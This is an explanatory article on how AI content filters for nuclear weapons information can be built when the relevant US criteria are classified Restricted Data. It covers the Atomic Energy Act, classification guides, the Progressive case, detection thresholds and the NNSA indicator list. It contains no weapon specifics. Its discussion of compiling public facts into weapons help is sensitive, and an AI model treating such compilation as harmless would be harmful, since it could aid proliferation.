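# AI content filters for nuclear weapons information when the criteria are classified

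## Nuclear secrecy law and how a content filter works

An AI content filter is a program that scans conversations with an AI model and flags those in which a user asks for help the developer does not want the model to give. A nuclear weapons filter is meant to flag requests for help with building a bomb and let through questions about power stations, radiotherapy, arms control and physics homework. In the United States, some of the knowledge needed to tell these requests apart is secret by law, and most people who work at AI companies are not allowed to see it. The best-documented attempt to build such a filter despite this restriction is by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. It was announced in August 2025.

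An engineer at an AI company must label each test question "concerning" or "benign" so that the filter can learn from her labels. A question about how a power reactor makes steam is easy to label. A question about how a certain metal behaves under pressure is harder, because it might come from a materials science student or from someone working on a weapon. The right label probably depends on which metal, how much pressure, and how exact a figure the user wants. A government document defines where in that range the secret information begins, but she has no clearance to read it. Even if she works with a physicist who has read it, he isn't allowed to tell her whether her guess is right.

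### Restricted Data and "born secret"

The secrets in question belong to a legal category called Restricted Data, which Congress defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the category covers three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; and the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is chiefly plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. The Act, as published on govinfo, defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop a weapon. The definition excludes a separable missile or aircraft that carries the device.

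The definition covers "all data" on the subjects it lists, and the third subject, read literally, includes the engineering of civilian power reactors. Reactor textbooks are legal because the definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act. That section, in Counsel Stack's copy, requires the Atomic Energy Commission (whose role here the Department of Energy has inherited) to determine from time to time which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Unlike most secrecy law, the Act therefore puts all data on these subjects in the category by default, and the data stays there until the government decides to release it.

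*Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a department booklet in the Federation of American Scientists' online archive, attributes the breadth to Congress's wish for firm government control over every aspect of a technology that seemed so destructive and so unlike other weapons. American physicists had already withheld their own papers voluntarily in the first years of fission research, according to a history of information control that the Federation also hosts. But the Act's policy section, in Counsel Stack's *Policy of Commission*, also calls for officials to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information on atomic energy, because science and industry depend on free criticism.

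The definition covers data regardless of who produced it. Lawyers and historians call information on these subjects "born secret" or "born classified" because it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. *Restricted Data*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, traces that reading to the words "all data" and notes that it extends to information no US agency created. On this reading, a private researcher could produce Restricted Data without ever seeing a government file. The same reasoning would apply to a passage that an AI model composed from public sources.

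The regulation that implements the Act, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, weakens this somewhat. Its present form dates from December 2018. The preamble to that version, in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), traces the department's authority over Restricted Data throughout the government to the Act. The current text, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, applies to any person, including a corporation, who generates information that could be Restricted Data. It presumes that new information that fits the definition is classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information generated by private persons in the United States outside a government contract is Restricted Data. They must make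 the decision in writing and cannot delegate it, and the department must then publish a notice of the decision, which need not reveal any details. How the presumption and this requirement fit together before a decision is not obvious from the text, so a cautious company lawyer would assume that the presumption applies.

Much of the reasoning officials must follow is public. Before classifying new information, the director must weigh seven criteria, including whether knowledgeable observers already know it, whether it would significantly help another country or a terrorist group towards a weapon, and whether publishing it would serve the public. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, he cannot classify it. Part 1045 also treats detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in making nuclear material as presumptively Restricted Data. It treats basic science,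 civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment technology), generic weapons effects and anything solely about health and safety as presumptively unclassified.

These lists settle the engineer's easy cases. The ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are on the unclassified list. Their properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are useful principally for weapons work, are on the secret one. The hard case is the wide range of physics between those two entries, which the lists leave open. The regulation also states that its presumptions hold as a rule but "not necessarily in every case".

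Part 1045 may also be given an expiry date. In a May 2026 rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the Department of Energy proposed to end a long list of its regulations automatically unless it renewed them. It gave most of them one year, but gave Part 1045 and six others five years because they protect people, facilities and information. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after adverse comments (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026), but an identical proposal was still pending at that time, with no date for a decision. If Part 1045 expired, the Act's definition would remain in force.

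### Other kinds of protected information

Most government secrets are National Security Information, a category that includes diplomatic cables and war plans. Information enters this category when an official determines, under an executive order (currently number 13526), that it needs protection. The document's marking normally gives a date or event after which the secrecy lapses. Restricted Data stays classified, however old it is, until an authorised person declassifies it. On appeal, an interagency panel can overrule an agency that refuses to release National Security Information, but it has no power over Restricted Data. Both categories use the same three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure would do. A third category, Formerly Restricted Data, mostly covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name.

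Several categories of information are unclassified but still controlled. The one most closely related to weapons is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, as published on govinfo, directs the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorised spread of unclassified information about atomic energy defence programmes in three areas: the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them and their material, and declassified weapon designs that were once Restricted Data. The Secretary may impose only the minimum restrictions needed, and only where disclosure would significantly raise the likelihood of illegal weapons production or of theft, diversion or sabotage. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $100,000, and criminal penalties are possible.

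For an AI company, the important limit is that the category covers only government information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) defines this as facts or concepts that the government owns, produces, commissions or otherwise controls, and it exempts basic scientific information. A model's paraphrase of a university lecture would not normally qualify, whereas the "all data" of Restricted Data has no such limit. But anything a government agency writes for a company's use is government information, and so could fall under these controls if it met the remaining tests.

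### Classification guides and the no-comment policy

Officials reviewing a report consult a classification guide rather than interpreting the Atomic Energy Act afresh each time. The guide states whether each specific item of information is classified and, if so, at what level and in which category. The Energy Department's Office of Classification develops the guides for Restricted Data, some jointly with the Defense Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or NASA. The Energy Department reviews them at least once every five years.

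Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a government treats as secret the exact temperature at which potters must fire a certain blue glaze. Its guide might have three lines:

- that the glaze contains cobalt: unclassified
- that the glaze needs a hot kiln: unclassified
- the firing temperature to within 50 degrees: Secret

Anyone with the guide can sort documents about the glaze in minutes. But an outsider could also learn from it exactly what to look for and what level of detail matters to the government, so guides are often classified themselves. Part 1045 requires agencies to safeguard even unclassified guides and restrict them to people with a need to know.

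Specially trained staff, whom the regulation calls "RD Derivative Classifiers", apply the guides to Restricted Data. They may work for the government or a contractor, must repeat their training every two years, and may rule only on subjects in which they have expertise. They must base each decision on a guide, a shorter bulletin of the same kind, or an already marked source document, and the marking on the result must identify the guidance used. If no guidance fits, the reviewer must refer the question through the agency to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers it and 90 days to complete a ruling on new information. In the meantime, everyone must treat the document as at least Secret.

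Guides also have to cover combinations of facts. Suppose the public knows that the glaze workshop owns only one model of kiln and that this model has only one heat setting. Together, these two facts reveal the temperature. Part 1045 calls this classification by association. It also has a rule for compilations, where many unclassified pieces become classified through their selection, arrangement or completeness. Under either rule, a conversation can be sensitive even when no single sentence in it is, which is a good reason for a filter to judge the conversation as a whole.

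Under the department's no-comment policy, set out in § 1045.65 of the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, someone with access who sees possible Restricted Data in the open literature must not "confirm or expand upon" its classification status or technical accuracy. According to the regulation, a comment can do more damage than the publication did because it shows readers which of the many claims in circulation is true. An unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information, although the department will consider declassification if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

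The phrase "neither confirm nor deny", which people often use to summarise the no-comment rule, comes from a different provision, on records requests. That provision lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists when its existence is itself classified. The no-comment rule does not mention denial, but a habit of denying wrong guesses would be just as revealing as confirmation. If a hobbyist's website guesses five firing temperatures for the blue glaze, and an official with access denies four and says nothing about the fifth, the hobbyist learns the secret temperature.

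The physicist in the engineer's meeting is in this position. If he corrected the labels in her spreadsheet against the guide, he would come close to violating § 1045.65 each time a question repeated a claim from the open literature. NNSA instead gave Anthropic a separate list of indicators, written so that a company could hold it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

AI engineers usually call a filter a "classifier", a word the regulation uses for people who mark documents. The filter takes the text of a conversation and returns a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1, that rises with how closely the conversation resembles the concerning examples the filter learned from. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter flags any conversation that scores at or above it. The operator's system may then block the answer, warn the user or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

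A filter's detection rate is the share of concerning conversations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it flags. Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other.

Take a test set of twenty conversations, ten that the engineer has labelled concerning and ten that she has labelled benign. The filter gives the concerning ones scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.68, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.31. It gives the benign ones 0.72, 0.58, 0.44, 0.35, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Three possible thresholds give these results:

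| Threshold | Concerning flagged | Detection rate | Benign flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

No threshold fully separates the two groups, because their scores overlap between 0.31 and 0.72. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An operator who thinks one miss is as bad as ten false alarms would count 50 points of harm at 0.8 (five misses), 22 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.3, and would choose 0.3. An operator who thinks a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss would count 5, 6 and 8 points at the same thresholds, and would choose 0.8. Choosing a threshold is therefore a policy decision. Real traffic makes it harder than this test set suggests, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear matters has an ordinary reason. With a false positive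 rate of only 1%, the filter would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million benign conversations.

All of these figures depend on the engineer's labels, which she has to guess at without the classified guide. Suppose the two lowest-scoring conversations in her concerning group, at 0.42 and 0.31, are actually harmless. Then at a threshold of 0.5 the filter caught all eight concerning conversations, although her spreadsheet showed a detection rate of 80%. If she lowers the threshold to 0.3 to catch the two she thinks she missed, she catches no more concerning conversations and flags six of the twelve benign ones. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the conversation at 0.22, which she labelled benign, is actually concerning, the filter misses it at all three thresholds, and at 0.3 her table shows 100% when the real figure is ten out of eleven. More test questions would not help if she labelled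 them by the same guesswork.

### Who can supply the labels

The people best placed to correct such labels work for or under NNSA, the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Congress created the agency in an October 1999 law. The statute, in CustomsMobile's copy, uses the term "nuclear security enterprise" for the facilities, technology and people of the national security laboratories and the weapons production plants. The laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Expertise is concentrated in this enterprise because the important knowledge is Restricted Data, which nobody can publish or teach openly. A university department or an AI company therefore cannot simply train its own specialists. Specialists learn the subject inside the enterprise, with a clearance.

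A weapons physicist at Livermore can recognise a question that matters, but that expertise does not give them the authority to decide whether a particular fact is Restricted Data. That depends on the classification guides and ultimately on the Office of Classification, which is in another part of the department. If a document that NNSA writes for an AI company might contain Restricted Data, a trained reviewer must check it against the guides before it can go to people without clearances.

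## Classified information and dangerous information are not the same

A trained reviewer can tell NNSA whether a document contains classified information, while Anthropic's filter is meant to withhold help with building a weapon. The two tasks overlap a good deal, because officials keep weapons information secret largely for fear of the help it would give. But a filter that followed a classification guide exactly would still make mistakes, because it would block some classified facts that would help nobody and allow some unclassified material that would help a great deal.

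### Three overlapping sets

Information is classified if the law makes it secret. It is dangerous if it would bring someone who lacks it closer to a working weapon. It is public if people without a clearance can lawfully get it, for instance in a library or on a website. Classification is yes-or-no, at least in principle, while danger and publicity come in degrees. A fact in an obscure foreign journal is less public than one in an encyclopedia, and a fact may be valuable to a national laboratory but useless to an amateur working alone.

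Suppose that the government in the blue-glaze example keeps its secrets in order to stop forgers:

| Fact about the glaze | Classified? | Public? | Useful to a forger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains cobalt | No | Yes | Barely |
| The firing temperature | Yes | No | Very |
| The firing temperature, after a hobbyist's website has printed it | Yes | Yes | Very, but he can already look it up |
| How many jars the workshop fires in a year | Yes | No | No |
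| How to hold any kiln at a steady heat | No | Yes | Yes |

A filter that blocked all classified information and nothing else would block some harmless facts and allow unclassified information that could help someone build a weapon.

Some real nuclear secrets have also stayed classified after becoming public. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains several examples. It is the full set of letters that the physicists Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, and Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, exchanged that year. Kidder wrote that the illustrations in a general encyclopedia's article on the hydrogen bomb were Secret under the classification guide of the time, although the text was not. He also wrote about a Soviet physicist who spoke freely to American audiences in 1976 about a technique that the United States classified. Officials in Washington then phoned the laboratories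 the Soviet physicist had visited and urged them to keep the talk quiet. When German fusion researchers later described a similar idea to Kidder, told him they knew it was classified in America, and asked whether they should work on it, he said he could not comment.

A filter that refused to discuss the encyclopedia's illustrations would withhold only what a bomb-maker could find in a library, and it might hinder other people. Kidder believed that declassification would speed up civilian research into fusion power, which draws on related physics. Bethe replied that the government's own fusion teams were strong enough to manage without outside help.

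The design principle of the hydrogen bomb is also nearly worthless to a beginner, however carefully a government guards it. Bethe and Kidder agreed that they need only worry about countries already able to build a fission bomb. Kidder went further and argued that the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was the supply of fissile material.

### When harmless facts combine

Under the compilation rule in Part 1045, a set of unclassified facts can be classified. This may look like a legal fiction, since a document made only of public facts seems to tell the reader nothing new.

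Suppose, though, that the glaze recipe has ten steps, and that potters' websites give three versions of each step, only one of which is right. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible recipes, and a forger who tried them in random order would need about 29,500 firings on average to find the right one. A page listing the correct version of each step would repeat only published instructions, but by selecting the right ones it would save him nearly all of that work.

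The value of the selection depends on how easily the forger can check the pieces one at a time. If he can test each step separately, he needs at most two trials per step, or twenty in all, and the page saves him much less work. The value also depends on whether the person who compiled the page knew which versions were right, since a page of guesses would look the same but be almost useless. A reviewer therefore has to know the correct recipe and how hard each part is to discover in order to judge how dangerous a compilation is.

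### United States v. The Progressive

An American court ruled on a compilation of this kind in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, had commissioned freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the production of nuclear weapons. Morland had a degree in economics, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. Over about six months, he read published sources, toured weapons facilities with the Energy Department's permission, and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. At his request, a congressman sent the department a list of questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. Morland had finished an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works by the end of February 1979.

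According to Judge Robert Warren's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine's managing editor then sent the department a copy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and asked the editors not to publish it. They offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Warren temporarily barred publication.

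In *'Born Classified'*, a New York Law Journal column, Goodale (1979) called the government's legal theory unique. The theory relied on the "born secret" reading of the Act, so the government did not have to prove a leak or an earlier decision to classify. It still had to show that the magazine had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

Both sides argued through sworn written statements. The most important were classified, and Warren considered them in private. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read them but could not tell their clients what they contained. Morland and the editors declined clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. As a result, Morland could not see the most important evidence against his article.

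The defence argued that a diligent reader could find or work out everything in the article. According to statements collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. In the same collection, a group of scientists said that an independent technical panel might well side with the defence, given what competent scientists could work out from public documents. Bethe, for the government, swore that the design concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

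On 26 March Warren ruled for the government. He wrote that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he had not found in public sources. He held that recognising and assembling the facts that had already appeared in scattered places had taken real skill. As an example, he cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

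He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. He thought only a country with a large, sophisticated industry and a corps of capable scientists could build a hydrogen bomb, with or without the article. But he worried that a medium-sized country might use it to avoid "blind alleys" and build a bomb sooner. He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had overlooked an elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that for about a year no other physicist noticed.

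Warren decided the case mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication might result in nuclear war. Before issuing the injunction, he proposed that five mediators with clearances, two of them weapons scientists and two from the media, try to settle the specific deletions. The mediation did not go ahead, and Warren issued the injunction, which he believed to be the first of its kind in American history. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* still describes it as one of very few cases in which a court has stopped a newspaper or magazine from publishing.

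The injunction lasted about six months, and in that time more of the disputed material kept appearing elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said someone had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled in June that the mistake had not put them in the public domain. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. In August Hansen wrote to a senator, setting out what he had deduced from public sources, and sent copies to newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order stopping the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, from printing it. Another paper, the *Madison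 Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September.

The Justice Department gave up the next day, saying that publication of the letter had made the injunction pointless. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* quotes the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, as putting its legal costs at $150,000 by then. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

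### Defending a secret in open court

The government could not defend its secret in public without helping to confirm it. Before the lawsuit, Morland's article was the work of an amateur who might have been wrong. The government's unclassified statements, and then Warren's published findings, confirmed that the article's central ideas were correct. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government had given away something nobody could have established from unclassified sources, and the department also classified their letter.

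Kidder made the same complaint to Bethe, writing that if the government was going to lose, it would have done better to let the magazine publish and say nothing. Bethe asked whether the government should allow the publication of any major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Both had a point. The government lets the article circulate if it says nothing, but it confirms the article's accuracy by suing. Which does more damage depends on how many readers would have believed the article anyway.

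The injunction also imposed something like the department's no-comment policy on the magazine. In a June 1979 recording held by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), Knoll discussed a *Milwaukee Sentinel* article on the same subject. His lawyers had told him that the court order did not allow him to say whether the article was accurate.

People with access to the classified information also disagreed about the danger. Warren rejected a proposal for a court-appointed panel of experts because he thought it would only add more conflicting opinions. Bethe and Kidder both had access and wrote to each other courteously for months, but still disagreed. Kidder eventually explained, and Bethe accepted, that they agreed on what each published article contained when read alone but disagreed about what would happen if someone collected the articles.

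Kidder reasoned that any government serious about a hydrogen bomb would assign competent physicists to search the literature systematically, perhaps by computer. He put the chance that they would miss the relevant articles, or fail to draw the right conclusion from them, at nil. Bethe thought a foreign scientist would have to be very astute to make the connection, and said the most creative scientists usually don't read much. France, with excellent physicists, had taken about ten years to get from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Kidder replied that the delay might have had other technical or political causes.

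The correspondence ends with an undated note in which Bethe kept his view of the French but told Kidder that he was right about two of the published articles. Kidder read this as an admission that the secret had been public for years. His reading may be too generous to his own side, since the letter Bethe was answering made only narrow points about those two articles. The dispute was less about physics than about who would read the articles and how hard they would try, which no classification guide could have settled.

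Warren's "disparity of risk" would not have settled it either. If one of the possible harms is nuclear war, even a very small chance of it outweighs almost any harm from censorship, and the same reasoning would justify suppressing the encyclopedia. To weigh the risk sensibly, a judge has to estimate how much a particular publication adds to it. Events since 1979 don't help much with that estimate, because it is disputed whether any more countries have built a hydrogen bomb, and nobody can say which programmes the article would have helped.

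### Why a company cannot draw the boundary alone

An AI company has to make such estimates for millions of conversations, and it has less to go on than Warren had. The case for outside help runs as follows:

1. A nuclear weapons filter should stop answers that would help someone build a weapon and allow the rest.
2. Between textbook physics and weapon design lies a range of questions where telling the two apart requires knowing which technical details are correct and which obstacles they would remove.
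3. Much of that knowledge is Restricted Data.
4. People who have it may not share it with a company that lacks clearances, or confirm the company's guesses.
5. The company cannot safely acquire it by research or learn it from experience.

If all five hold, a company working alone cannot place the boundary accurately in that middle range. It needs help from someone with access, in a form that person is allowed to give.

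A company would have difficulty learning through research or experience what a nuclear weapons filter should block. A spam filter improves because users report the messages it missed. A nuclear weapons filter gets almost no such feedback, since a user who obtained dangerous help is unlikely to report it, and the result might not be visible for years. If the company did its own weapons research, it would produce the information it wanted to contain, and its notes might be born secret. A retired weapons designer could steer the company away from foolish choices, but he would still have to protect what he knew, and explaining his reasons might disclose it.

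A company without any access to classified information is guessing which information is dangerous, and it cannot tell how good its guesses are. This does not mean that a government would judge the danger well, since the Bethe–Kidder letters are evidence that people with full access can disagree about it.

### Blocking the whole subject

A company could avoid the problem by refusing every question about nuclear technology, because it would then not need to know exactly which information is classified. Broad refusal works best on topics where hardly anyone has a legitimate need for an answer. For example, a company can decide without government help that its model should not design a hydrogen bomb.

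Blocking all conversations on nuclear matters would shut out many legitimate users. If a hundred of a million such conversations came from people seeking help with a weapon, a total block would stop those hundred but also the other 999,900, including conversations with reactor operators, hospital physicists, treaty negotiators and students. Even in the *Progressive* case, the Energy Department said it wanted only certain passages removed. Warren defended the injunction partly by arguing that the public could debate nuclear policy without those technical details. But many people who use an AI model need technical details for purposes unrelated to weapons.

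A total block would also need a boundary, because weapons work draws on metallurgy, explosives, computing and fusion research, and someone would have to decide how much of each to include. A user could ask about the behaviour of a metal without mentioning anything nuclear. To catch the questions that matter without blocking all of materials science, the company would again have to know which details are significant. Blocking the whole subject therefore makes sense as a temporary measure, or for a company that sees little value in nuclear questions, but the company would still need expert knowledge.

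### Science that has been public for decades

The US government published an official account of its wartime bomb project in August 1945, and that October President Truman told Congress that the essential theory was already widely known. In 1979 a writer with an economics degree worked out the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb. On one view, the premise that much of the necessary knowledge is secret is therefore out of date, and a company can learn all it needs from a good library. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues similarly that Anthropic's filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

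The objection is right about basic science. A filter that refuses to explain fission protects nobody and treats a well-known fact as dangerous. The objection is weaker for detailed questions in the middle range, because the public literature mixes correct statements with mistakes and guesses and doesn't mark which are which. A company that based its filter on that literature would probably overprotect well-known facts and miss an obscure one that mattered.

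The public availability of information also matters less when the help consists of finding and combining it. Kidder was sure that the hydrogen bomb secret was no longer secret because he pictured a team of trained physicists making a thorough search. Bethe was less worried because he pictured people who would not read enough or would not see the connection. An AI model trained on a large part of the published literature could supply some of the reading that Bethe assumed would be missing, even if it had never seen a classified document. Whether a given model can also pick out the correct pieces has to be tested. If it cannot, its compilation would be of little use.

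### Danger as the target

A nuclear weapons filter should therefore judge an answer by its danger, meaning how much it would add to what the person asking could already find and do. Classification is useful evidence of danger, because the officials who classify information must weigh the same danger and know things that the company does not. But a published illustration can remain classified as Secret for years after the classification has stopped protecting anything. A well-chosen set of unclassified facts can also save a weapons programme months of work before any official has reviewed it.

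A company still has a legal reason to care about classification itself, since the Act's prohibition applies whether or not a leak took place. But it cannot apply a classification guide it has never read. It can instead use advice from people who know the secrets and have thought about who might be asking, and who can say which subjects and what level of detail should raise concern.

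## Indicator lists: what a government can share

NNSA gave Anthropic an indicator list, a set of topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is about weapons development. The agency had to describe its concerns in enough detail for engineers without clearances to build a filter, but not so much that they could work out the classified information.

### How an indicator differs from a guide entry

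The classification guide for the blue glaze listed the firing temperature, to within 50 degrees, as Secret. An indicator describes a conversation rather than a fact. One for the glaze might read, "the user wants kiln settings for a cobalt glaze and also asks how to make new jars look old". Many potters ask about kilns and many decorators ask about ageing, but someone who asks about both may well be a forger. The company that holds the indicator then decides whether to block the answer or have someone review the exchange.

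A guide entry has to be definite because a reviewer must decide whether a document is Secret. An indicator can be vaguer, since a company does limited harm by flagging a few too many conversations. It can also include evidence that doesn't belong in a guide, such as what the user seems to be trying to do and how exact an answer they insist on.

An indicator list does not state whether specific information is classified, so it is probably not a classification guide as the Department of Energy defines one in Part 1045. It can still reveal secrets, because the people who write it know them. The guide entry for the glaze withholds the firing temperature, so a careless indicator about "users who ask about firing between 1,210 and 1,230 degrees" would reveal more than the guide does.

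### What is known about the NNSA list

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year before the two sides began work on a filter. NNSA drew on that testing to write a "carefully curated" set of indicators meant to distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote them at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to receive them. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED in October 2025 that the list consists of topics and technical details and is "controlled but not classified". She considered this status crucial because it allowed Anthropic's technical staff and other companies to use the list.

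Doing the testing first probably helped. An official who starts from a classification guide will tend to list whatever is secret. Spending a year reading a model's answers also shows an official which ones would have helped somebody, which is closer to what the filter should measure. But the testers saw only that year's models, so the list will need revising as models improve.

Neither organisation has published the list's length, any of its entries or the dates of any revisions, or explained what "controlled" means. The list might be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, with the penalties that category carries, or it might fall under the government's broader category of Controlled Unclassified Information. Or Anthropic may only have signed an agreement not to pass it on. The list's status determines who at the company may read it and what happens to an employee who leaks it.

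It is also unclear whether another company would get the list from Anthropic or have to ask NNSA. Anthropic wrote that it was making "these resources" available to other leading AI companies, without specifying which ones. A spokesperson said that others could easily implement the tool, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Journalists who covered the announcement disagreed about what the filter is for. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gives conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what it can block. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* uses a scientist asking about reactors as its example of a legitimate user. The second account fits Anthropic's own description much better. But some reactors make plutonium for weapons, so the list could well include a few kinds of reactor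 question, and readers have no way to check.

### Releasable reports and published thresholds

Governments have long written versions of secret documents for people who are not allowed to see the originals. Intelligence agencies put a "tear line" across some reports and, below it, write a second version for allies or local police that omits the sources and finer details. Part 1045 provides for classified addendums, in which an author can collect the secret parts of a document so that the rest can circulate. It also provides for portion markings, which show which paragraphs or phrases are secret. The Energy Department intended something similar when it offered to help rewrite Morland's article.

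All of these methods remove secrets from a text and leave the rest. This works when the recipient needs only the conclusion. A police force, for example, can act on a warning without knowing who supplied it. But a filter needs the part that the censor would remove, because the technical details separate a concerning question from a harmless one. If an official deleted the Secret entry from the glaze guide, the company would learn only that the glaze contains cobalt and needs a hot kiln. A filter built on those two facts would flag every amateur potter. Somebody who knows the secrets therefore has to write an indicator list from scratch.

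The Energy Department's published booklet of subject-area indicators and key words for Restricted Data is a closer precedent. It lists subjects and words that may mean a document contains Restricted Data. The department could publish it because the list can be crude. If a reviewer stops too many old documents, the government loses some time, but a chat filter that reacted to the same words would flag most students of Cold War history.

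Export-control lists are more exact, and they are public. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, publishes lists of materials and equipment that need a licence, and many entries state a technical threshold. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, cite a similar case, the international convention on protecting nuclear material. Its annex defines the most strictly guarded category by quantity in kilograms and percentage of enrichment.

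Governments can publish these figures because manufacturers need to know whether their products require a licence, and because knowing the threshold for a machine does not give anyone the machine. However, a buyer who knows the threshold can order a machine just below it. Many countries therefore also require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter has reason to suspect a weapons purpose.

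When a list covers information, the threshold itself may be what the user wants to know. Even an entry without a number can direct readers to a subject they had not thought of. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, publishes material from its nuclear work only after expert review, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* gives "information and attention hazards" as the reason. An attention hazard is the harm done by drawing attention to an idea, even without explaining it.

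### The guard band and its price

Suppose a factory hardens tiles by a process that works only above a secret temperature, 730 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Users ask an AI model about heating tiles, and their questions are spread evenly over the scale. Answers about temperatures above 730 could help a rival factory, but answers about lower temperatures are harmless because the process doesn't work there.

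If the government gives the company a list with the entry "above 730", an engineer who knows that the government never adds a margin learns the secret temperature. One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. About 1,000 temperatures were possible before she read the list, and it takes about ten halvings to get from 1,000 to one, so the entry gave her about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97).

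If the entry is "above 600" and she knows only that the government has left some margin, she learns that the secret lies somewhere in the top 400 degrees, which is log₂(1,000/400), or about 1.3 bits. The stretch from 600 to 730 is a guard band, an extra range that the criterion covers to hide the secret boundary. The filter therefore also blocks the harmless questions in that range, which are 13% of all questions.

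The government could choose a narrower or a wider band:

| Entry on the list | Temperatures still possible | Information given away | Questions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 730, known to be exact | 1 | 10 bits | 0% |
| Above 700 | 300 | 1.7 bits | 3% |
| Above 600 | 400 | 1.3 bits | 13% |
| Above 400 | 600 | 0.7 bits | 33% |
| Every temperature | 1,000 | 0 bits | 73% |

These percentages are shares of all questions. The entry "above 600" gives a detection rate of 100% but a false positive rate of 18%, because 130 of every 730 harmless questions fall inside the band. Precision is about 68%, so roughly a third of the flagged questions are harmless.

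In the table, "above 700" cuts the leak from 10 bits to under 2 in exchange for only 3% of questions, but this works only if the engineer doesn't know how wide the band might be. If she knew that the government never used a band wider than 50 degrees, "above 700" would leave her with 50 possible temperatures, and she would have learned 4.3 bits. If she knew that the band was always exactly 130 degrees, she could add 130 to 600 to get the secret.

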